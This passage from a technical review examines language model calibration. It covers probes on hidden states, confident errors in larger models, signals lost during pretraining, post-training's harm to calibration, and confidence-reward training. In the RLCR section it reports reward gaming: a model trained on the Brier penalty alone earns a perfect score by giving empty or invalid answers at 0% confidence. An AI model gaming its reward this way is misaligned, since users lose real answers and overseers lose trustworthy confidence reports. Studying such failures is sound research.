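It is less clear how much a linear probe on the final hidden state can add beyond entropy. For the main adapter, the probe had an AUROC of 0.964 and entropy had 0.967, so the probe added nothing. For a second adapter, which the team trained together with a small uncertainty head, a probe reached 0.982 and entropy only 0.623. The advantage of reading the hidden state appears to depend heavily on how the model was trained.

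In that second adapter, much of the margin's signal disappeared before the output head. Its AUROC for telling learned from unseen entities was 1.000 at layers 29 and 30 but only 0.725 at the last layer, 36. The 0.725 is hard to reconcile with the 0.993 that the paper reports elsewhere for the margin in the same experiment. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to the last layers preparing the state for output. If they are right, part of the loss happens in the backbone, before the final state reaches the head.

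The first of two remedies tested was to train a small network to predict from the final hidden state whether the answer would be right, while also updating the adapter. This training disturbed how the model stored its knowledge, and the result was worse than leaving the model unchanged. The network's AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.953 for the same kind of network trained on frozen states, and the margin's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.728.

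In the second remedy, the team first trained the adapter on the codes, then trained the head to predict the margin while the adapter kept training on the codes, and finally froze the adapter and trained the head to predict correctness. The head's confidence output reached an AUROC of 0.932. Its predicted margin had a lower AUROC, 0.898, but a cutoff on the margin that caught all the wrong answers kept 58.5% of the right ones, compared with 0.5% for the first remedy. The ordinary probe still had a higher AUROC than either output, at 0.982.

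### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues also argue that the problem grows with model size. They define $C$ as the share of wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), which requires a top probability of roughly 98% or more, and propose the law

$$C = e^{-c/\bar\Delta}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between the top two logits on wrong answers and $c$ is a constant.

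The derivation starts from the tendency of entropy to fall as this gap grows. In the models measured, entropy dropped below 0.1 at a gap of about 5, where the top token is about 150 times as probable as the runner-up. $C$ is then the share of wrong answers with a gap above 5. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$, that share is $e^{-5/\bar\Delta}$, so $c$ should be about 5. The best-fitting value was 5.87.

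The team tested the law on 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The law accounted for 88% of the variance across 21 combinations of model and question set. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the average gap on wrong TriviaQA answers rose from 0.86 to 3.01, and the share of errors that were confident rose from 0.3% to 21%. With $c = 5.87$, the formula gives shares of 0.1% and 14%. With the largest model's own measured cutoff of 4.75, it gives 21% for that model.

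Model size is not the only influence on the share of errors that are confident. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, that share on TriviaQA was 2.5% for Falcon3, 7.1% for Qwen2.5 and 20.2% for Mistral. Liang and colleagues report that undetectable errors make up about 18% of all answers from a 14-billion-parameter model on NQ-Open and about 7% on TriviaQA.

The law usefully describes overconfidence, but both sides of the equation summarize the output distribution, so it cannot show that hidden states hold a signal that the output has lost. A rising $C$ does not even show that entropy has become a worse detector, because larger models may also be more confident when they are right.

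Better evidence comes from a test that doesn't need a list. On TriviaQA, the team trained linear probes on hidden states from about three-quarters of the way through each model, using only answers that were not highly confident. They then tested the probes on the confident answers. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for output entropy. Entropy was bound to do poorly because the test included only answers with almost no entropy, and such probes may partly detect output confidence in another form. Still, the probes could use hidden states to separate correct answers from incorrect ones when entropy, the usual summary of the output, was little better than chance.

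Liang and colleagues misread the 0.75 AUROC as meaning that 25% of confident errors leave no internal signal. An AUROC does not give the share of errors that a probe can detect.

They also trained small networks of increasing width on 500 associations. At width 16, unseen items were 1.2 times as far from the nearest center as learned items, and at width 256 they were 153 times as far. Over the same range, the share of errors that were confident rose from 52% to 99%, but accuracy on the learned items fell from 90% to 55%. The widest network's entropy was 0.26 on learned items and 0.004 on unseen ones, so it was more certain about the unseen items.

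### Uncertainty that does not reach the output

The March 2026 version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper claimed more broadly that models reliably detect uncertain questions but fail to use that information. The experiments compared 500 easy factual questions with 2,000 impossible ones, which had false premises or lacked necessary details. A third set combined TruthfulQA with questions about obscure facts, and the models answered only 20 to 30% of it correctly.

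In Qwen2.5, the distance between the average hidden state for factual questions and the average for uncertain ones grew from 0.33 at the first layer to 156 at layer 27. In three language models, the hidden states of uncertain questions also spread out in 1.3 to 1.6 times as many directions around each point as those of factual questions. The paper puts this ratio at two to three, but that larger ratio comes from an image generator.

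Small movements along the line between the two averages hardly changed the next-token probabilities in the last layers. Ruscio and Thompson concluded that the models store uncertainty where the output head barely responds to it. But their control experiment found the same low sensitivity along random directions, so the weak response was not specific to uncertainty. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the sensitivity was 5.85 along the uncertainty direction and 5.98 along a random one.

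They also blamed the training loss. Its gradient is zero only when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, so they argued that training always pushes toward certainty. This is true of a single example, but the average loss over many examples is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities.

They trained a linear classifier to separate factual from uncertain questions using the model's hidden states, then added its output, multiplied by a gain, to the logit of a word such as "unsure". Refusals on the third set of questions rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B. However, models answer 20 to 30% of those questions correctly, so refusing nearly all of them also discards correct answers. The classifier had learned to recognize a kind of question, but not to tell which of those questions the model could answer.

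### A readable answer is not readable uncertainty

Ruscio and Thompson later revised the paper under the title *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The revision corrects their mistake of applying the final normalization twice when extracting the models' outputs. With this error, the computed top token matched the model's real top token at most 34% of the time in five Qwen3 models, and never in some of them. After the correction, it matched at least 98% of the time. An appendix lists the changes from a "submitted version", but that version's claims differ from those in the March text, so the appendix does not establish which of the March measurements were affected.

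When a model gets a factual question wrong, the first token of the right answer is sometimes readable in an earlier layer, meaning that it ranks above difficult decoys there. Ruscio and Thompson tested this with three methods. The first applies the output head directly to the earlier layer, the second applies a learned correction before the output head, and the third uses a trained probe. Across eight main models, the right token was readable in 23 to 42% of failures with the first method, about 33 to 43% with the second and 27 to 31% with the third. It was readable with all three methods in only 10 to 16% of failures. Some of these results are due to chance, since a probe trained on scrambled labels still found the right token in 11.5 to 13.5% of failures in the five Qwen3 models, about half the rate of the real probe.

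This signal affects the output. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction for the right token from the layer where it was most readable, the token's final score relative to a wrong alternative dropped by 1.4 to 3.5 logits. The model's general preferences may help explain why the right token still loses. An average final state, which has no information about the particular question, favored the wrong token in 67 to 82% of failures, and this preference correlated with how common the tokens are.

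The team then edited the final hidden state to give the right token a typical amount of support. This edit made the right token the top choice in 83 to 92% of failures, while comparable random edits worked less than 1% of the time. Only 30 to 38% of the full answers were correct, because the edit applied only to the first token and the model sometimes completed a different name with the same beginning. The edit also worked less often in small models outside the main eight, recovering 47% of first tokens in the smallest Qwen3.

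These recovery rates are not evidence that the model knew the answer, because whoever makes the edit has to supply the right token. Among failures matched for how far the right token was behind, the edits recovered readable answers less often than unreadable ones in all 16 comparisons, although some of the differences could be chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the first reader, the edits recovered 75% of readable answers and 92% of unreadable ones. If the edits were releasing knowledge that the model already had, they should have worked best where the answer was readable.

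Better evidence of hidden knowledge comes from pairs of prompts that ask for the same fact, where the model succeeds with one wording and fails with the other. Ruscio and Thompson copied the outputs of every component in the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failed one. This recovered the right first token in 65 to 100% of cases, compared with 0 to 7% when the copied outputs came from a run on a different fact. The samples were small, with 18 to 45 pairs per model. In these cases the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it, so a better prompt would help more than an admission of ignorance.

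A usable uncertainty signal has to be available without knowing the correct answer and has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A correct answer that is readable in an earlier layer doesn't provide this. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and someone finds "Canberra" in an earlier layer. They have to know the answer to look for it, and "Sydney" may be just as readable there, with nothing in the result to mark either as wrong. Ruscio and Thompson measured readability among failures, so their results can't show whether it separates failures from successes. They caution that a readable token is not a belief. A model could also have an uncertainty signal without a readable answer. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it could have a clear internal sign that it lacks information about the person, with no correct date readable at any layer.

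## Signals that form and then disappear during training

A head that reads hidden states can recover a signal that the output head obscures, but it can't recover one that the hidden states no longer contain. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, state the underlying principle as an inequality. Let $F$ be the fact of interest, $h$ the final hidden state, $z$ the logits and $t$ the model's top choice. In terms of mutual information, the principle is

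$$I(F; t) \le I(F; z) \le I(F; h)$$

Each term is the amount of uncertainty about $F$ that an ideal reader could remove by observing $t$, $z$ or $h$. The model computes $z$ from $h$ and $t$ from $z$, and computation cannot add information about $F$. The same holds from layer to layer, so if training has removed a signal from the backbone, no later readout can recover it.

Training almost never removes a signal completely, because the final hidden state is still enough to identify the prompt. In practice, a signal has disappeared when no reasonably simple probe can find it at any layer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) argues that this happens to some language models during pretraining but not to others.

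### Measuring what hidden states add

Carmichael's signal indicates that the model is about to predict the next token badly. To measure it, Carmichael runs a frozen model on Wikipedia text and records the loss, the highest next-token probability, and the length (norm) of the hidden state at some layer for each token. A linear regression predicts the loss from the other two numbers. Each token's label records whether its loss was above or below this prediction, and a linear probe learns to predict the label from the hidden state.

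The final step compares the probe's score $s$ with the loss $\ell$ on new text. Carmichael converts all the quantities to ranks, subtracts from $s$ and $\ell$ whatever the two controls $c$ can predict linearly, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{s \mid c},\; r_{\ell \mid c})$$

A second, stricter correlation, $r_{\text{OC}}$ ("output-controlled"), adds a third control, the loss predicted by a small network that reads the last layer's hidden state. A positive $r_{\text{OC}}$ means the probe found information in a middle layer that the small network did not find in the last layer.

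In the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's score had a raw correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The correlation fell to 0.289 with the first two controls and to 0.140 with the third. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models. Most of what such a probe detects is therefore output confidence, which can be measured without a probe.

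Some of the remaining signal is also in the output. Suppose a model gives its top token 50% in two contexts. The expected loss is 1 bit if the other 50% is on a single token, and 6 bits if it is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens. A probe that detects this difference passes the first two controls, although the entropy of the output shows it just as well. When Carmichael added entropy as a control, the correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The stricter $r_{\text{OC}}$ does not control for entropy directly, and a network with 64 hidden units may not compute entropy well from the final state. Widening the network to 512 units made no difference in Qwen 2.5 7B, but "output-independent", Carmichael's term for what $r_{\text{OC}}$ measures, is probably too strong.

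### The Pythia models

Pythia is a family of public models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and general training schedule. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Carmichael measured all eight sizes, plus a second 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the text without duplicates.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | $\rho_{\text{partial}}$ | $r_{\text{OC}}$ |
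|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **410M** | **24** | **16** | **0.105** | **0.043** |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **1.4B** | **24** | **16** | **0.106** | **0.003** |
| **1.4B, deduplicated** | **24** | **16** | **0.100** | **−0.012** |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

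The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer all have values near 0.10, while the other six range from 0.21 to 0.38. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too weak to use, because random and undertrained probes score near or below that level. No layer of the three low models did much better. A small nonlinear probe raised the 1.4B model's value from 0.129 to 0.172 on a separate test set, which is still lower than the values for the other six models.

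The checkpoints show when the difference arises. The 1B and 1.4B models both have hidden states 2,048 numbers wide. The table below gives perplexity, which is the average loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Training step | 1B: $\rho_{\text{partial}}$ | 1B: perplexity | 1.4B: $\rho_{\text{partial}}$ | 1.4B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
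| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models have the signal almost from the start and lose most of it by step 16,000. The 1B model later regains it, but the 1.4B model does so only briefly. Both become far better at predicting text during training, so the loss curve doesn't reveal this difference. The 1.4B model's 24-layer design can evidently support the signal, since the signal was present at step 1,000.

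The table also shows how unsteady the measure is. At step 16,000 the 1B model would have counted as collapsed, and at step 64,000 the 1.4B model would have counted as healthy. Carmichael repeated each measurement with seven probes, but each row of the first table comes from a single training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs of the same model.

Carmichael reports a p-value of 0.036, because the two collapsed sizes are the lowest two of eight and there are 28 ways to choose two. But the collapsed sizes are not the only Pythia pair with the same layer and head counts, since the 2.8B and 6.9B models also match. The chance that the lowest two would form either pair is 2 in 28, or 7%. The deduplicated run gave the same result, which makes a coincidence less likely.

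Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of depth and head count can't be separated. The paper's title also claims more than the other model families support. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and hidden-state coordinates, yet score 0.313 and 0.093. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, 16 heads and 1,024 hidden-state coordinates, like the collapsed Pythia 410M, but scores 0.290. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe determines which designs collapse, so architecture can determine the outcome only within one recipe.

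### Lost, or already in the output?

A low score could mean either that the hidden states have lost the signal or that the output already expresses all of it. If a model's next-token distribution were exactly right, its expected loss would equal the entropy, and the hidden states could not help predict the loss any better than the output does. The model would then score zero once entropy was among the controls. At step 256, the models had learned little (their perplexity was above 1,400), and much of what the probe found may have been information they did not yet use in their predictions.

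Better prediction alone can't explain why the signal disappears, because the largest Pythia models predict better than the 1.4B model and still have it. But adding entropy as a control lowers Pythia 410M's correlation from 0.107 to 0.035, which fits either explanation. Comparing how well entropy alone predicts the loss in the 1B and 1.4B models would help distinguish the two explanations.

A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that a signal is absent. When Carmichael trained and tested a probe on C4, a large collection of web pages, the probe scored −0.029 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which suggests no signal, but a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.191 on the same pages. Four of the other six models showed the same pattern. For the collapsed models, however, Carmichael gave the probes more data than the healthy models' probes had needed, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain those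 failures.

Other signals become easier to read as training goes on, even in the same model. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list of six pairs, then some distracting words, then asked for the partner of one item. In Pythia 1.4B, the accuracy of a middle-layer probe for the right partner rose at each of seven successive checkpoints. Final accuracy was between 65% and 71% in the models with at least a billion parameters, compared with 17% for guessing among the six. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracks probes for truth through the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. With a million labelled examples, their error rate fell from 28.6% after 10,000 steps to 11.1% in the finished base model. So even if pretraining erases Carmichael's signal, some information relevant to reliability remains.

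### Does the surviving signal catch errors?

Carmichael applied the probes trained on Wikipedia text, unchanged, to three chat models answering questions about reading passages, medicine and common misconceptions. For each set, the probe flagged the 20% of answers it scored as most doubtful, and output confidence flagged its own 20%. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, the probe alone caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of the errors, or about one in eight. (The paper's abstract describes these as confident errors, but the percentages are shares of all errors, and the errors that confidence missed need not have been very confident.)

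One in eight is roughly what random flagging would achieve. If confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors, flagging a random 20% of answers will catch a further share of $0.2(1-c)$ that confidence missed. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the medical questions wrong, so flagging 20% of its answers could catch at most half of the errors. Random flagging would then add at least 10%, and 16% if confidence were no better than chance. The probe added 13.4%. For GPT-2's next-token predictions, where Carmichael did compute the random baseline, the probe caught 14.9% and random flagging caught 13.0%. On misconceptions that the chat models asserted confidently, the probe had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57.

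These results are consistent with the target, which is token loss rather than truth. A fluent falsehood that is common in the training text has a low loss. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

Carmichael's lasting contribution may be the idea of "signal engineering", or designing training to preserve or strengthen a chosen signal in the hidden states. Judging from the checkpoints, the time to intervene is probably after the signal forms and before it fades, but Carmichael did not test any such training.

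### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by training on people's preferences or on rewards for correct answers. The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration is a plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense credit that report with the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

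Newer measurements mostly agree that instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping the probabilities of the answer options into ten bands. The error averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned ones, and 0.22 when the tuned models received the questions in their usual chat format. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. Models also assigned an answer a probability of being true about 16 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user.

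In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors on open-ended factual questions, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Across five pairs of models, these errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. This partly reflects higher confidence overall, since confident right answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. The share of confident answers that were right is a better comparison. Calculated from their counts, it fell from 96 to 97% in the base models to 74 to 89% after post-training. The post-trained models also scored 8 to 11 points lower overall in this setup, which suggests that the format did not suit them. But when three of them received the same bare prompts as the base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

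Recalibration can repair inflated confidence as long as right answers still score higher than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that this ordering was also weaker in instruction-tuned models. They sampled repeated answers and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The AUROC of this measure was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones, hardly better than guessing. If they included only highly confident answers, as in the rest of that experiment, that selection partly explains the low figure.

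### Which stage does the damage

Suppose a model's evidence favors one village church over the other by 60 to 40. Under the pretraining loss, the best it can do is to give the first village 60%. Now suppose that training rewards it with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it names the first village with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. A model trained fully on this reward would always name the first village, and its output would no longer show that the evidence was weak.

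Nakkiran and colleagues predicted on similar grounds that calibration should survive supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not necessarily later stages. Among the versions of Mistral 7B they compared, the base and fine-tuned models were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Huang and colleagues provide some causal evidence. When they limited how far DPO could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

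*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning made models overconfident on multiple-choice questions, whichever instruction dataset they trained on. This can happen even though the training loss is a proper scoring rule, because such a rule only favors calibration on text like the training data, and exam questions differ from example chats. A related measurement suggests that the harm accumulates over later training stages. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked OLMo-2 models to make random choices with stated probabilities. The share of misplaced probability was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. However, this test measured how closely the models followed a requested distribution, not their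 confidence in facts.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has mixed effects. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with a reward for correctness alone. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Other rewards can correct much of this. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the effect also depends on when confidence is measured. A model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence in the finished reasoning was a better guide to which answers to trust than that of models trained with the other methods compared.

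Some studies found improvement. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence on competition math. The calibration error was 0.75 for a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.24 for a version fine-tuned on long reasoning. This gain came from accuracy, which rose from 10% to 66%. If both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence must have been about 85% for the chat model and 90% for the fine-tuned version. A further version trained with reinforcement learning improved in a way that accuracy can't explain. Its stated confidence better separated correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the fine-tuned version and 0.70 for the chat model.

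On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the chat model and the two reasoning models all had an AUROC of about 0.61. Across SimpleQA and another factual set, the chat model declined to answer 2,492 times, while the reasoning models declined 76 and 63 times. Zeng and colleagues did not test base models, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning restored what earlier post-training had damaged. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes the gains in calibration to slow, exploratory reasoning, since ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when given examples of it to imitate.

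### Hidden states after post-training

Post-training seems to change the hidden states less than the output. In Carmichael's comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models, the signal never fell by more than 0.009, and in the smallest Qwen model it rose from 0.215 to 0.312. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the direction separating true from false statements was highly similar before and after post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that probes for truth in OLMo-3 made fewer errors after post-training, regardless of how many labelled examples they had.

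Huang and colleagues applied Mistral 7B's output head to its earlier layers and found that confident right and confident wrong answers followed much the same course. In both, the gap between the leading tokens stayed near zero until about 85% of the way through the network, then grew sharply. They drew the more pessimistic conclusion that the hidden states give no early warning of a confident error. But their method detects only what the output head can turn into a next-token prediction. The probes that Liang and colleagues trained directly on hidden states partly separated right from wrong confident answers.

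## Training a model to report its chance of being right

Rewarding a model only for right answers teaches it to commit to an answer even when its evidence is weak. One fix is to change the reward and leave the output head as it is. The model states its confidence along with its answer, and the reward depends on both.

### Why the Brier penalty favors honesty

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports a confidence of $q$. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The Brier penalty is $(q-c)^2$, and its expected value is

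$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared difference is zero only at $q = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 when the model reports 60%, 0.33 when it reports 90% and 0.40 when it reports 100%.

An existing answer is either right or wrong, so the chance $p$ that it is right needs an interpretation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, treat $p$ as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computation. In practice, $p$ is how often the model is right across all the cases it cannot tell apart. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by always reporting its overall accuracy.

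The Brier penalty works badly as a reward on its own. The term $p(1-p)$ is zero at $p = 0$ as well as at $p = 1$, so a model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero, because it gave empty or trivial answers and reported no confidence in them.

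### Adding a reward for being right

Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the penalty from the usual point for correctness:

$$c - (q-c)^2$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer it considers most likely. In the example of the two village churches, the evidence favors the first village 60 to 40. Naming the first village at 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Naming it at 100% earns 0.20, naming the second village at 40% earns 0.16, and giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% earns 0.

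The balance between the two terms matters. If the penalty counted double, an honest report would earn $2p^2 - p$, which is negative below 50%, and a deliberate mistake would pay better than a sincere guess. The log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it completely, because it has no upper limit. With a 1-point bonus and natural logarithms, an honest report earns

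$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

and this stays below zero until $p$ reaches about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly. With the log loss, it gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. On real questions, the log loss caused no such collapse, but it lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Giving an invalid answer at 0% confidence earns a higher reward only when the model is unsure, and most real training sets include many questions that the model can answer.

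### What RLCR changed

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The team removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer. For each question, the team sampled 32 responses and trained the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely. They trained a comparison model with the reward for correctness alone.

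The table gives results for ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both needed paragraphs present, and averages for six other question sets.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, probability of its answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
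| Same model, judged by a second 7B model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR model, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR hardly affected accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% for the correctness-only model.

The calibration gain is large, but the second row limits what we can conclude from it about lost information. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Ordinary reinforcement learning had distorted the scale of those probabilities, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration could have repaired the scale. Of the other six datasets, token probabilities ranked answers better on the two math sets and RLCR did better on the other four. RLCR's clearest advantage was on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for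 the token probabilities.

Much of the improvement also came from learning the model's average accuracy. The correctness-only model reported close to 100% confidence in every answer, so its Brier score on HotpotQA equaled its error rate, 0.37. A model that reported its average accuracy, 62%, every time would have scored 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, so reporting the average alone would have achieved more than 80% of the gain.

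RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 on held-out questions built like the training set, with paragraphs missing from the passages. The model had probably learned to detect when the passages did not contain the answer, which is useful but easier than detecting a gap in what it learned from pretraining.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, though the written analysis helped somewhat. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR was less effective in other models. On HotpotQA, it cut the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2 7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B, and the AUROC was only 0.58 in both.

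### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its answer first, holds that answer fixed, and rewards only the confidence the model then reports. If that confidence is $q$, the reward is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This is the log score that collapsed in the guessing game, but it is much safer here because training never rewards the choice of answer. The model reports confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the method clips the extremes so that no penalty is infinite. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training.

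Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. They ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 after the answer and read the model's logits for those 101 tokens. Softmax over these logits alone gives a probability $q_i$ for each number $i$, and the loss is the average Brier penalty:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Ordinary gradient descent can minimize this loss directly, without sampling different confidences and scoring them. Training used 2,000 questions with one answer each and took about four minutes on four GPUs, whereas each Rewarding Doubt run took a week on one.

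The expected loss is a weighted average of the penalties for each number, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the number nearest to $p$. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the ideal model puts all its probability on "67". The spread over confidence tokens therefore doesn't represent doubt about the 67% itself, and a model can't learn to represent that doubt from single right-or-wrong labels.

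| | RLCR | Rewarding Doubt | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | correctness minus Brier | log score | average Brier over tokens |
| Part of the output it trains | reasoning, answer, confidence | confidence | mainly confidence |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Test questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| Calibration error | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.48 → 0.04 |
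| AUROC | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

The starting point for RLCR is the model trained only for correctness, and for the other methods it is the model before confidence training. The models and test conditions differ, so you can't use the table to rank the methods. ConfTuner's result also depended heavily on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. For Llama, Li and colleagues added an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the output text to keep the model close to its original behavior, but its accuracy still fell from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning steps.

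Most of the signal that this training puts into words seems to have been readable in the model beforehand. Both papers compare their method with a small classifier that reads hidden states. On TriviaQA, a trained probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.86 for Rewarding Doubt and 0.78 for the probability of the answer's tokens. Li and colleagues gave their classifier the same shape and starting weights as the output head and trained it on frozen final hidden states. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 over five question sets, compared with 0.67 for ConfTuner. They argue that training the whole model lets it preserve confidence information in the final state, but the difference, 0.02 before rounding, is weak support for this, and the classifier did slightly better than ConfTuner on TriviaQA. The largest exception was Qwen2.5-3B, where Rewarding Doubt reached 0.91 and the probe 0.80, but the probe's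 score came from a different and much less accurate set of answers.

### New subjects

RLCR does well on average on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence is much too high on some question sets and much too low on others. After training on HotpotQA, the model got 12% of the SimpleQA questions right, with a calibration error of 0.34, and 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, with an error of 0.30. If the errors within each set all ran in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. Giving every question in a set the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that set, would have produced an average Brier score of 0.17 over the six sets. That is better than RLCR's 0.21, though nobody knows those accuracies in advance.

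Rewarding Doubt also transferred unevenly. After training on TriviaQA, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, the error stayed at about 0.29, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The probe trained on TriviaQA transferred worse, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets.

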